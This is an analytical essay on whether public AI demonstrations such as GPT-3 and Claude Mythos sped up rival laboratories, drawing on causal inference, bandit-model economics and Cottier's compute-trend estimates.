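# Did a Public AI Breakthrough Speed Up Rivals, or Were They Already Close?

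## What a demonstration can change and what has to be estimated

When one AI laboratory shows that something can be done, its rivals often do the same within months, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether those rivals learned from the demonstration or were already close. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Within weeks, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it similarly capable, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

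Whether rivals were already close matters to anyone deciding whether to announce a result. Keeping quiet hardly delays rivals who were about to reach the result anyway, but announcing it helps those who were further away get there sooner, even if the announcement leaves out the method. This is the demonstration effect, the change in a rival's work that comes from learning that something is possible, apart from any method the leader published or any output the rival copied. In independent discovery, by contrast, a team reaches a result without knowing that anyone else has. A discovery that two or more people or teams make independently is called a multiple.

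Most of the AI cases concern language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write new text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build them. They begin with pre-training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the total amount of calculation is called the training compute. Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes on the way to an answer, and a reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long one first. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, stood out for its training compute, and the company's o1, from 2024, was a reasoning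 model. Rivals may need quite different amounts of time to match these two kinds of advance.

### Lag and speed-up

The lag is the time between the first public demonstration and a rival's matching result. Anyone with two dates can work it out. The speed-up is the thing people usually want to know, and it needs a date that nobody has:

speed-up = T(without) − T(with)

Here T(with) is the month the rival actually reached the result. T(without), the counterfactual date, is the month the rival would have reached it if the demonstration had not happened. Only T(with) can be observed, so T(without) has to be estimated.

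Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) defines the effect of a treatment on a single unit as the difference between its outcomes with and without the treatment. (The order of subtraction used above is the reverse of Holland's, so that time saved is positive.) In one of the paper's examples, a schoolchild spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can observe the child's test score under the new programme but not the score the same child would have got under the old one, so we can't observe the effect on that child. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Similarly, once a laboratory has heard the news, we can't observe how long its work would have taken without it.

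Suppose a leading laboratory demonstrates a new result in month 0, and three rivals, Alder, Birch and Cedar, publicly match it 3, 6 and 9 months later. Alder had finished two months before the demonstration but hadn't told anyone. Birch was partway through and would have finished in month 10. Cedar was working on other things and would have finished in month 20 if it had heard no news from anyone.

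| Rival | Lag in months | Actually had the result | Would have had it | Speed-up in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 | month −2 | month −2 | 0 |
| Birch | 6 | month 6 | month 10 | 4 |
| Cedar | 9 | month 9 | month 20 | 11 |

Alder is the only laboratory that gained nothing from the demonstration, but someone following the news sees only the lags of 3, 6 and 9 months and might well conclude that Alder reacted most sharply. Longer lags happen to go with larger speed-ups here, but they don't have to. If Cedar had been on course for month 9 all along, its lag would still be 9 months and its speed-up would be zero. If Alder had been idle, and the result was so easy to build that three months was enough, its lag would still be 3 months and its speed-up could be any size.

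Holland stressed that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause, so the time a demonstration saved depends on what would have happened without it. Cedar's month 20 assumes that nobody shows the result, but Alder already had it. If Alder would have gone public in month 3 regardless, Cedar would have heard the news three months later than it did and, needing nine months from then, would have finished by month 12. Cedar therefore gained 11 months compared with no demonstration by anyone, and only 3 compared with the leader alone staying silent. Both numbers are correct, but a laboratory estimating what its own silence would achieve should use the 3-month figure, because one demonstration cannot save a rival more time than would have passed before the next, equally convincing one.

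Holland described two ways around the Fundamental Problem. One is to assume that things stay the same, as when an experimenter assumes that a piece of equipment would behave today as it did yesterday. For a laboratory, this means assuming that its pace before the demonstration would have continued without it. The other is to estimate an average effect, rather than the effect on a single case, by comparing many units that received the treatment with many that did not. In the example, the average speed-up is 5 months, and a good comparison could recover that figure without showing that the demonstration did not speed up Alder at all. Both methods depend on assumptions that, as Holland says, nobody can test.

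The comparison is hard to make for AI because a public demonstration reaches every serious rival on the same day, leaving no group of rivals who haven't seen it. Secret discoveries are the closest substitute. They can be used to estimate the rediscovery rate, which is the chance per month or year that someone else finds a result that hasn't been made public. At a steady 5% a month, the average wait would be 20 months.

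### How a release can help a rival

A demonstration can help rivals just by showing that something works, even if it reveals nothing else. In *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm, the philosopher Nick Bostrom observed that the "mere demonstration" that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to succeed in building it. A well-prepared developer can fill in the details. Bostrom distinguishes this from a related effect, in which the news draws attention to an idea everybody has already read about. Someone searching among countless possibilities gains a lot from learning which few are worth pursuing. Both are part of the demonstration effect, but the second may matter more for AI, because laboratories have many more research ideas than they have chips to try them on.

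The time a rival saves by using a published method is separate from the effect of a demonstration. Rivals can learn how to build a system from papers, code and downloadable models, and this would save them time even if they had never doubted that the system could work. The boundary is blurry in practice because an announcement nearly always hints at the approach. A fair rule is to attribute to the demonstration only what a competent rival could have inferred from the result alone.

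Copied outputs also fall outside it. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who improved a model with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Distillation needs an existing model to copy, so it cannot advance the frontier, but it can spread an ability quickly even when the original developer publishes nothing about its methods.

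Knowledge also spreads when staff change employers. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) describes earlier research on "learning by hiring", in which firms acquired technical know-how by recruiting engineers from firms that had it. Much of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but have not written it down. An engineer who has it brings the new employer a method, so this is not a demonstration effect and can happen without any demonstration.

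A rumour before a release that reveals only that something works has the same effect as a public demonstration, so it counts as part of the demonstration effect. But it makes a rival's start date weaker evidence of independent discovery. A rival that began work after hearing a rumour in January, but before the announcement in April, would look to outsiders like an independent discoverer. Secrecy doesn't reliably prevent this because, as Bostrom notes, someone who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable.

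The last channel is commercial pressure, which can work in either direction. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 just one week after Anthropic had launched its latest model (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model*, 2026). *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) uses an economic model to show that the advantages of being first can lead firms to deploy AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost. A speed-up can therefore be negative. Pressure counts towards the demonstration effect when managers put more people or chips on something because they learn it is possible, but not when a company already has the technology and learns only that customers want it. Google was roughly in the latter position when ChatGPT appeared, because it already had a chatbot, LaMDA, in house.

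Forecasters often put all of this into a single number. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying agreements to restrain AI, gives a follower two sources of progress:

monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's level − follower's level)

The constant δ is the share of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month with knowledge from the leader. It combines the effects of papers, hires and news, and it applies to the whole gap even if the leader hasn't shown its work to anyone. Bostrom suggested a similar idea for military technology, that information may leak faster the further ahead the leader is. Using a single constant is reasonable for forecasting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a demonstration. It is also hard to estimate from history, because a follower with strong research of its own and a low δ can progress for a long time almost exactly like one with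 weak research and a high δ.

The paper also uses "lag" differently. Its calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level of ability, which is six months at the start of the model. The lag defined above is measured from a public event instead.

### Having it, releasing it, and moving the field

A rival often releases a product much later than it gains the underlying capability. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, the models behind the best-known AI systems each spend months in internal use before the public sees them. Anthropic decided to deploy Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, according to its system card (the document that describes a model and its tests), and announced it in April. A demonstration by the leader may change one of a rival's dates without changing the other. Suppose Alder had planned to launch in month 7 but launched in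 month 3 because of the leader's announcement. If it gained the capability no earlier than it otherwise would have, measuring AI progress by launch dates would wrongly show a four-month speedup.

It can also be unclear whether the rival has the capability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a small, undefended company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck. But the newer Mythos also completed a second simulation, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI had caught up with the version of Mythos that AISI tested first, but Anthropic then improved its model. OpenAI was, however, first to make a model at this level available to everyone. On 30 April, the software developer Simon Willison, passing on AISI's evaluation,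 remarked that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos and, unlike Mythos, open to everyone (Willison, 2026). So whether OpenAI came first or second depends on which event one dates.

Evidence that a breakthrough saved rivals time does not, by itself, show that the field as a whole will reach its next milestone sooner. Birch and Cedar saved 15 months between them, but the next major result might still arrive on the same date if the leader gets there first without their help. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the leader advances on its own path, and diffusion only determines how fast the follower catches up. Real laboratories do learn from those behind them, so faster followers could bring the next milestone forward. They could also delay it if everyone drops a more promising line of research to copy the leader.

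### The minimum build time test

Without seeing internal documents, an outsider can tell from dates alone that a rival started work before a demonstration if the rival matched it in less than the minimum build time. That is the shortest time in which a capable team could produce the result from scratch. Alder matched the demonstration after three months, so if the minimum is four months, Alder must have started at least a month before the demonstration.

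The demonstration may still have sped up a project that was already under way. Two people might have started the project but made little progress until the news arrived and management gave them a hundred colleagues. If a rival takes longer than the minimum time to match the result, the test can't show whether it started before the demonstration. Birch and Cedar both took longer than the four-month minimum, so the test can't distinguish between them, even though Birch had been working on the problem before the demonstration and Cedar had not.

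The conclusion also depends on correctly estimating the minimum time a rival would need to reproduce the result. If the estimate is too high, quick imitators will be mistaken for independent discoverers. The estimate has to assume the fastest route actually open to the rival, since a team that can refine a model it already has, or distil from the leader's, will need far less time than one that must begin with pre-training. It also has to reflect the speed of development in the year in question, because development keeps getting faster.

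GPT-5.5 passes the test comfortably. It came out on 23 April, in the same month as the Mythos announcement, and pre-training alone takes weeks or months. In March, The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a report that OpenAI had finished pre-training a model codenamed Spud, which turned out to be GPT-5.5. Altman told staff in a memo to expect it in "a few weeks". Holland would call the memo a pre-exposure fact, one fixed before the treatment arrived, and it gives a rough date for when the model would have come out without the announcement. The model came out at about that time, so the April announcement probably did little to hurry it. This fits AISI's view that skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, which OpenAI was pursuing anyway. But Anthropic had been using Mythos internally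 since about the end of February, and if OpenAI heard about it before Altman wrote the memo, "a few weeks" may already have been a hurried schedule.

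## Economic models of how one lab's success changes another's research

The minimum build time test can show that a rival started before a demonstration, but not how the rival would have progressed without the news. That depends on how sure the rival was that the approach would work and on what it stood to gain. Economists have modelled both. Their models can't be used to estimate when a real lab would have succeeded without the demonstration, but they help predict which labs it should speed up, which it should not affect, and which it should even stop.

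### Research when nobody knows whether the idea works

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, imagine people choosing between two slot machines. One pays a steady, known income. The other either pays lump sums at random times or never pays anything, and the only way to find out which is to play it. (A "bandit" is a slot machine, and "exponential" describes the random waiting time.) Their examples are health authorities trying a new drug and oil companies exploring an untouched site. A laboratory deciding whether to use its computer chips on an unproven idea faces much the same choice.

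Suppose a lab's managers believe with probability p that an approach works. If it does, success comes at a rate λ while the lab works on it. At λ = 0.1 a month, that means ten months on average. If the approach doesn't work, success never comes. Each month without success is therefore some evidence against the approach, though it could also be bad luck. A workable approach would leave the lab empty-handed after t months with probability e^(−λt), and an unworkable one would do so for certain. Bayes' rule then gives the lab's new belief:

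p(t) = p0·e^(−λt) / (1 − p0 + p0·e^(−λt))

Here p0 is the lab's initial belief. A belief of 0.7 falls to 0.63 after three months without success and to 0.56 after six.

Suppose success brings a one-time prize V and the work costs c a month. The expected gain from working is pλV a month, so the lab should continue while pλV exceeds c and stop when p falls to c/(λV). It has no reason to continue below that cutoff in the hope that its prospects will improve, because p can only fall without a success. In the original model, a success also brings a stream of further income, but the cutoff has the same form if V includes that income's present value.

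Let V be 100 and c be 5, which puts the cutoff at 5/(0.1 × 100) = 0.5. A doubter with p0 = 0.3 never starts on its own, because it would pay 5 a month for an expected gain of 3. If a rival succeeds, the doubter's belief jumps to 1, its expected gain rises to 10 a month, and it starts. A believer with p0 = 0.7 is already working and gives up after about 8.5 months without a success. If the approach works, there is a 43% chance that the believer has not succeeded by then, and the news matters only in those cases. In the other 57%, it would have succeeded on the same day without the news.

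If nobody ever demonstrated the result, the doubter would never reach it, so its speed-up from the leader's demonstration would be infinite. The table is based on the more realistic assumption that some other lab would have shown the same thing 24 months after the leader, and on the assumption that the leader's demonstration comes just as each lab is deciding whether to begin.

| Starting belief | Months before giving up | Chance of no success by then, if the approach works | Average speed-up in months |
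|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 100% | 24 |
| 0.7 | 8.5 | 43% | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 11% | 0.2 |

All three labs have the same average lag, because once the news is out they are all certain and take ten months on average to match the leader. They differ only in what they believed and were doing before the news, which we can learn only from records and testimony.

### Doubt, chips and engineering

Now take a lab that is certain the approach works but has only half as many chips, so that its success rate is 0.05 a month and its monthly cost is 2.5. With or without the news, it works on the project and needs 20 months on average, so its speed-up is zero. The same is true of a lab that believes in the idea but is stuck on the engineering. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) argued that if every developer had the same algorithms, they would still differ mainly in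 computing power and data. A demonstration alone doesn't provide computing power or data. The model therefore predicts a large speed-up where doubt was the obstacle, as it may have been for GPT-3's rivals, and a small one where the obstacle was computing power or engineering.

In practice these obstacles are hard to separate. If chips become scarce and the monthly cost rises from 5 to 8, the cutoff rises to 0.8. A lab that puts its chance of success at 0.7 then doesn't start, and its managers could honestly say that they couldn't spare the chips. But they would still start after the news, because a lab that is sure of success expects to gain 10 a month, which is more than the cost of 8. Certainty would make no difference only if the cost rose above 10. So even when an executive says that chips were the bottleneck, the company might have found them if it had been sure.

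### When second place is worth less

In the model of Keller and colleagues, a rival's success doesn't hurt the lab, because each player has their own machine and one player's winnings take nothing from anyone else's. In real races, one player's success often reduces what the others can gain. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) models firms investigating a new technology, where the first to commit earns more whether the technology turns out to be good or bad. Each firm has to weigh the advantage of committing first against the risk of being wrong about the technology.

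Suppose the prize for second place is 40. Even a lab certain of eventual success then expects to gain 0.1 × 40 = 4 a month, less than the 5 it spends, so it stops. The doubter stays out, as it would have anyway. The believer, which had expected 7 a month, drops a project it might well have finished, so its speed-up is negative.

More generally, the news changes the expected monthly gain from pλV to λW, where W is the second prize. The work becomes more attractive only if W/V is greater than p, that is, if the runner-up's share of the prize is larger than the lab's earlier chance of being right. At W = 60, the doubter's expected gain doubles from 3 to 6, so it starts work. The believer's expected gain falls from 7 to 6, but it carries on because 6 is still more than 5. Since the believer is now certain it is right, it will never give up, so the demonstration can make its project more likely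 to succeed even while making it less profitable.

Second place probably pays quite well for AI companies, since rivals often match each other's results. W could even be greater than V if a company without a matching product would lose customers it already has. Bostrom mentions a simple model in which openness about capabilities intensifies a race even when it reveals nothing useful for design. But the rivals that caught up are a biased sample, because a lab that quietly dropped its project after the leader's announcement has no matching result, and so no lag to count. The best measurements of how much researchers lose by coming second are from scientists whom others beat to publication.

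A rival's breakthrough also can't discourage a firm until the firm learns of it. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, firms can't immediately see each other's breakthroughs, so a firm may keep working towards a first prize that another has already won. This gives a leader a reason to announce early. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) shows why a leader may also have a reason to wait when research has several steps and the reward for each step goes to whoever first shares the solution. In one example, two equally able researchers face an easy step followed by one that takes twice as long. Sharing the easy step earns its reward at once but lets the other researcher start on the hard one. Keeping it secret gives a one-in-three chance of finishing the hard step before the other researcher has solved the easy one. If the hard step's reward is more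 than four times the easy one's, both researchers do better by keeping the easy solution secret.

Public demonstrations therefore over-represent results that the leading lab thought it could safely reveal. The speed-ups they caused may be a poor guide to what would have happened if the lab had revealed the results it withheld.

### Waiting for somebody else to try

A lab that believes in an idea may also wait for a rival to pay for testing it. Suppose the second prize is again 100 and delay costs nothing. A believer that tests the idea itself has a 40% chance of succeeding before it gives up and spends about 33 on average, for a net gain of about 7. If it waits while a rival does the testing, it has the same 40% chance of learning that the idea works. It can then spend 50 on average for a guaranteed prize of 100, so waiting is worth 20.

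In reality, delay does some harm, and Keller and colleagues include that harm in their model. They still find that free riding makes every equilibrium inefficient if players act only on their current beliefs. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.) When all the players behave alike, they abandon the idea at the same level of optimism as a single player would, however many of them there are. If nobody succeeds, ten labs together will have done no more testing than one lab would have done alone. They also start splitting their effort between the new idea and the safe one earlier, while they are still fairly optimistic.

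The labs would do better as a group if they tested more than each would alone. Suppose three labs agreed to share the costs and benefits of testing the doubter's idea. A success would bring 100 to the lab that had it and a net 50 to each of the other two. The total of 200 lowers the cutoff for testing to 0.25, so the idea would be worth testing at a belief of 0.3, although none of the three would test it alone.

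Free riding makes evidence about beliefs harder to interpret. Old memos might show that a rival's researchers were convinced of an idea long before the leader demonstrated it. If they were waiting for someone else to go first, the demonstration could still have saved them as much time as it saved a rival that doubted the idea. To show that the demonstration made little difference to them, the evidence must also show that they were already working on the idea. Free riding should be weak, however, where the second prize is small, and with a second prize of 40, waiting is worth nothing.

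Microsoft has openly followed such a strategy. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, said that the company preferred to build models three to six months behind the leaders and "play a very tight second", according to NBC San Diego. He gave cost as the main reason. A company that waits six months can learn the leaders' methods as well as what is possible, so this is not pure free riding on a demonstration. Microsoft could also wait because it had secured exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, as Semafor's *Microsoft's AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* recounts. A year later Suleyman told Bloomberg, for *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026), that the goal was now the state of the art. Soon afterward he told Semafor that Microsoft had taken six months to match the models that had been the best a few months earlier. Microsoft's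 lag in 2025 is therefore a poor measure of what it was able to build, because the lag reflected a business decision.

Labs can often see that a rival is hiring or buying chips without seeing its results. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) adapts the bandit model to this situation by letting players observe each other's choices but not their outcomes. A player may then keep experimenting to make the others think it has succeeded, hoping that they will experiment too and it can free-ride on their work. In equilibrium, the players experiment more than they would if the results were public. A burst of activity at one AI lab could therefore set off a burst at another before any lab has demonstrated anything.

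*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) relaxes the assumption that a single success settles the question. If doubt remains after a success, a pioneer has an extra reason to persist, because its success may persuade others to experiment, and it will learn from their results. Many AI demonstrations leave this kind of doubt, since they show that a method works at one scale but not whether it will keep working at ten times the cost.

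People may be less put off by free riders than the theory suggests. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) had groups of four search a board of hexagons for hidden treasure. About 5% of the hexagons held treasure, in clusters of three. The first find in a cluster was worth 320 points and the other two 80 each, but a first find raised the chance of hitting another nearby to at least a third. In one version of the game only the finder could use that knowledge, and in the other everybody could. Players invested more effort overall when everyone could use the finds, although in theory sharing should weaken the incentive to look for first treasures. Lampert and colleagues connect this with people's tendency to give rare events too little weight, which would make a large but unlikely prize a weak motive. But overall effort includes the easy follow-up searches,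 so the result doesn't show that players were equally keen to go first.

The game also shows why being late needn't discourage a searcher. A search next to a known treasure was worth about 27 points on average, compared with 16 for a search in unexplored territory, even though the prize near the known treasure was only a quarter as large.

### Is copying easy?

In December 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that it is comparatively easy to copy something that is known to work. In the bandit model, it is easier in the sense that it costs less money. A lab that is certain an idea works spends 50 on average to get a success. A lab that believes the idea works but isn't certain spends about 33 for a 40% chance of success, or about 82 per success. The certain lab spends less per success because it spends nothing on ideas that fail.

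Being certain that a result is possible doesn't shorten the work. The certain lab still needs ten months on average, the same as the believer would if it kept going. If rivals copy a result quickly as well as cheaply, something must have raised their success rate, such as a published method, a new employee or the leader's own outputs. People usually count all of these as "copying", so Altman could be right about copying even if the demonstration effect were small. As the head of a company that others were trying to catch, he also had a motive to make their work sound easy.

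Altman came back to the subject in *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026). Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, asked why AI models had suddenly become good at programming. Altman said that OpenAI had wondered why several companies' models reached that point at about the same time. He offered better reasoning, more user feedback and more data as possible explanations, all of which could have reached every lab independently. He added that once you know something is possible, it is much easier to pursue it "with vigor". He didn't say how much each of these factors had contributed, and it isn't clear that he could have.

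### What the model leaves out

One limitation of the model is that it fixes each player's effort, whereas real budgets can rise after the news. If a demonstration persuades a company to double its spending, and this doubles the success rate to 0.2 a month, the average wait falls from ten months to five. Even a lab whose researchers were certain all along then gains five months. This may be common, because the people who believe in an idea often don't control the money. A research team can spend years putting an idea's chance of working at 0.9 while the finance department puts it at 0.3.

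The model also treats the news as a plain yes or no, with no hints about the method. If hints double the success rate at no extra cost, even a second prize of 40 is worth 8 a month, and the discouraged lab resumes its research. Bostrom describes the effect of hints with a model he calls too simple to be realistic. In it, building an AI system takes several key ideas, and each arrives independently at a constant rate. If that rate is 0.1 a month, a lab that needs three ideas has a 70% chance of finding any given one within a year and a 34% chance of finding all three. If the demonstration gives one away, its chance of having all three by then rises to 49%.

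Even an impressive demonstration by a rival can teach a lab almost nothing about which version of an idea to try next. Suppose a lab is 90% sure that exactly one of ten versions works and has no favourite among them, so it gives each a 9% chance. The rival's success shows that one of them works but not which one, so each version's chance rises only to 10%.

Finally, the model has no minimum build time. A project is as likely to succeed in its first week as in its fiftieth, so a doubter that starts on the day of the news has a 26% chance of matching the leader within three months. That is far too high for a system that needs months of pre-training. Adding a four-month minimum to every project would raise the average lag from 10 months to 14. If those months cost too little to affect the decision to start, the doubter's speed-up would still be 24 months, because the doubter would have needed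 the same four months whenever it began.

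## Estimating GPT-3's effect from computing trends and interviews

If doubt held rivals back, a demonstration should have saved them a lot of time. In a study for the research organisation Rethink Priorities around the turn of 2023, Ben Cottier tried to estimate how much time GPT-3 saved them. The organisation's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises his findings. His best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. (DeepMind had the same parent company as Google but ran its own research.) This is the most explicit estimate of its kind for an AI model, and the arithmetic is simple enough to redo by hand.

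### Why GPT-3 makes a good test

Cottier estimated that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and he concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers to build such a model. He thought they lacked the insight that these models are very useful and that making them larger improves them predictably. In the bandit model's terms, they had a high success rate and a low p.

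OpenAI also did not release GPT-3's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. For two years, anyone who wanted the weights of a similar model had to build one, and the models built in that period provide a series of dates to compare.

Cottier counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was a dense neural network, meaning that it uses all of its parameters on every input, and had learned by predicting the next piece of text from the text before it. Its training also had to take at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of the 3.1 × 10²³ that GPT-3 took. By September 2022 he had found 13 such models, including GPT-3.

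The threshold measures a model's training compute rather than its capability, which matters for the first public match, HyperClova. The South Korean internet company Naver announced this Korean language model, which has more parameters than GPT-3, in May 2021. One database lists its training compute as half the threshold, while two rough calculations give about ten times as much. Cottier thought it only 50% likely that HyperClova was at least as powerful as GPT-3.

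### When the field would have got there anyway

Cottier first estimated when an expert in early 2020 would have expected a model of GPT-3's size. Using a database of training compute kept by the research group Epoch, he excluded GPT-3 and extended the trend until it reached 3 × 10²³ operations. The date depended heavily on which models he included, so he fitted five trends and gave each a weight.

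| Models on the line | Arrival, in months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep-learning era | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models, recent large-scale era | 9 | 0.2 |
| All kinds of AI model, recent large-scale era | 75 | 0.1 |
| All kinds of AI model, whole deep-learning era | 33 | 0.2 |
| Unusually large models only | 22 | 0.1 |

The weighted average is 25 months, which would put a GPT-3 equivalent in June 2022. Cottier thought this was too late, because most of these trend lines run through the middle of the data and a model like GPT-3 would be above average in compute. He therefore made another estimate from the upper edge of the trend. Language models fairly often used ten times as much compute as the trend line gave for their date. Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, used 1.1 × 10²³ operations when the line was at about 10²². He estimated that a GPT-3 equivalent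 would arrive when the line reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute, which would be in late July 2020, two months after GPT-3 came out.

His other estimate came from a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab and whom he doesn't name. This person thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs in its direction "about a year earlier" than they would otherwise have gone, and added that it was hard to know for sure. Cottier read that as 12 months. He gave the average trend a weight of 0.3, the upper edge 0.5 and the researcher 0.2:

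0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The 75-month line hardly affects the estimate because it has only 3% of the total weight. Other choices matter much more, although this one looks like the weak point because it implies that a GPT-3 would have arrived in the second half of 2026.

| Change to the calculation | Months earlier than expected |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Drop the 75-month line | 9 |
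| Use only the two language-model lines for the average trend | 8 |
| Weight the three estimates equally | 13 |
| Swap the weights of the average trend and the upper edge | 15 |
| Put the upper edge at 3 times the line instead of 10 | 15 |
| Ignore the average trend altogether | 5 |

The result depends mostly on how far above the trend line a leading model would normally be, which Cottier judged by eye. Compute for language models was growing about sixfold a year, so a factor of ten is worth 15 months. Subtracting those from the trend line's estimate of 17 months gives the upper-edge estimate of 2 months. With a factor of 30, GPT-3 would have come about five months late. That factor isn't absurd, since a Google translation system from 2016 used more than 300 times the compute on the trend line at the time. Cottier excluded that system as too extreme to have shaped anyone's expectations, which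 seems reasonable, but it still shows how loosely leading models followed the trend.

### Why the interval is too narrow

Cottier gave the 11 months a 90% interval of 5 to 17. He got there by taking the standard deviation of the trend-line results without the 75, which is 10 months, and using it as the margin of error on each of the three estimates. If their errors are independent, the combined margin is

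10 × √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 6 months

and 11 ± 6 is 5 to 17. But the errors aren't independent, because the average trend and its upper edge come from the same data. If all three errors moved together, the margin would stay at 10 months and the interval would be 1 to 21. Cottier himself noted that correlation should make it wider.

He also didn't mention that one standard deviation either side of the middle of a bell curve covers only about 68% of the possibilities. Covering 90% takes 1.64 standard deviations. With that correction, the interval is 1 to 21 months if the errors are independent and about −6 to 27 months if they move together. So the trends can't rule out that GPT-3 arrived roughly when it should have.

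### From a surprise to a speed-up

A model that arrives 11 months early does not necessarily speed up other developers by the same amount. Cottier used the 11-month figure as a starting point and adjusted it using judgement rather than a formula.

He lowered his estimate to six months partly because of Iulia Turc, a former Google software engineer who had worked on language models. Turc told him she didn't think GPT-3's size and results had surprised leading researchers, and called it "impressive from an engineering point of view". He also thought the compute trends didn't adequately reflect the growing interest in language models at the top laboratories since 2018. He widened the interval to 1 to 18 months because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

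The best evidence that news of GPT-3 had an effect comes from Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the paper on Gopher, DeepMind's answer to GPT-3. Irving told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up language models for AI alignment research soon after Irving joined from OpenAI in October 2019, "but GPT-3 did add an organizational push". This is consistent with a team that already believed in scaling but still needed the budget for it. It rules out DeepMind having started from nothing in May 2020, but it doesn't show whether the push sped up the work by one month or twelve.

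Turc's answer is weaker evidence for a small speed-up than Cottier took it to be. An engineer who expected a larger model to work better could still be surprised that a company would pay for one. Turc also told him that laboratories like Google clearly had the resources before OpenAI did, but that it was unclear whether such a model "would have been a priority". Google's record supports this. It had trained Meena with a third of GPT-3's compute four months before GPT-3 appeared, and at sixfold growth a year it would have reached GPT-3's level by about August 2020. Yet PaLM, the first Google model that clearly beat GPT-3, didn't come out until April 2022, and a shortage of chips can't explain that gap. If Google could have built such a model but chose not to, GPT-3 may have saved it a great deal of time by showing what it was missing.

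Cottier gives a single figure for both companies, but GPT-3 probably sped up Google more than DeepMind. He says OpenAI was focusing on scaling the most, DeepMind less and Google less still. DeepMind already had work under way that the news could speed up, whereas Google had to be convinced, and the bandit model predicts a larger speed-up for a company that had doubts.

Cottier also gave six months as the time it would have taken anyone else to discover a model like GPT-3, or the scaling laws behind it, if OpenAI had published neither. For the model, the two estimates are hard to reconcile. Six months after May 2020 is November 2020, but even with the help of the news, DeepMind finished training Gopher only in December. If the news saved DeepMind six months, it would otherwise have finished in June 2021, 13 months after the GPT-3 paper. Both estimates can be right only if someone would have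 found the scaling laws well before building the model, or if Cottier meant six months later than the first rival actually managed.

This affects how much time GPT-3 could have saved Google. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the next convincing demonstration might have been Gopher, which DeepMind would have finished in mid-2021 by these estimates. DeepMind actually kept Gopher to itself for a year. With the same delay, Google might not have heard about it until 2022, unless somebody else had supplied a demonstration sooner.

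### What the six months include

Even if the figure of six months is correct, it doesn't measure only the effect of demonstrating that a large model works. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which showed that a model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as its size, data and compute grow. A rival that read it also learned how much improvement to expect from a given amount of money. The GPT-3 paper then described the model's design. Cottier couldn't separate the effects of the publications, the publicity and what people inside the industry already knew, and Irving didn't specify which of these had spurred DeepMind.

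Smaller developers relied much more on published methods and shared tools. Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and released the result, OPT-175B, in May 2022. Cottier estimates that its final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of GPT-3's, mainly because newer chips did more computation per dollar. Meta also used Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's free software for training very large models. These savings came from two years of other people's work, so they are weak evidence of how much Meta gained from learning that GPT-3 was possible. Cottier first judged OPT-175B about equal to GPT-3 based on 14 benchmarks, but added a note in January 2023 that it was very likely significantly worse overall.

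### Papers that came out months late

Publication dates are a poor guide to when labs had their models. Cottier guesses that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper came out. He allows three months for evaluation and writing, which leaves four months of deliberate delay. A senior member of OpenAI confirmed the delay to the researcher Toby Shevlane and described it as a concession to worries about advanced AI. He or she also recalled the strain of holding back a result that someone else might publish first.

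DeepMind waited longer. It trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020 and published the paper in December 2021. Cottier thinks the paper could have been ready nine months sooner. The distance between the two laboratories therefore depends a great deal on what one measures:

| From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper | Gopher paper | about 18 |
| GPT-3 trained | Gopher trained | about 14 |
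| GPT-3 paper | Gopher trained | about 7 |

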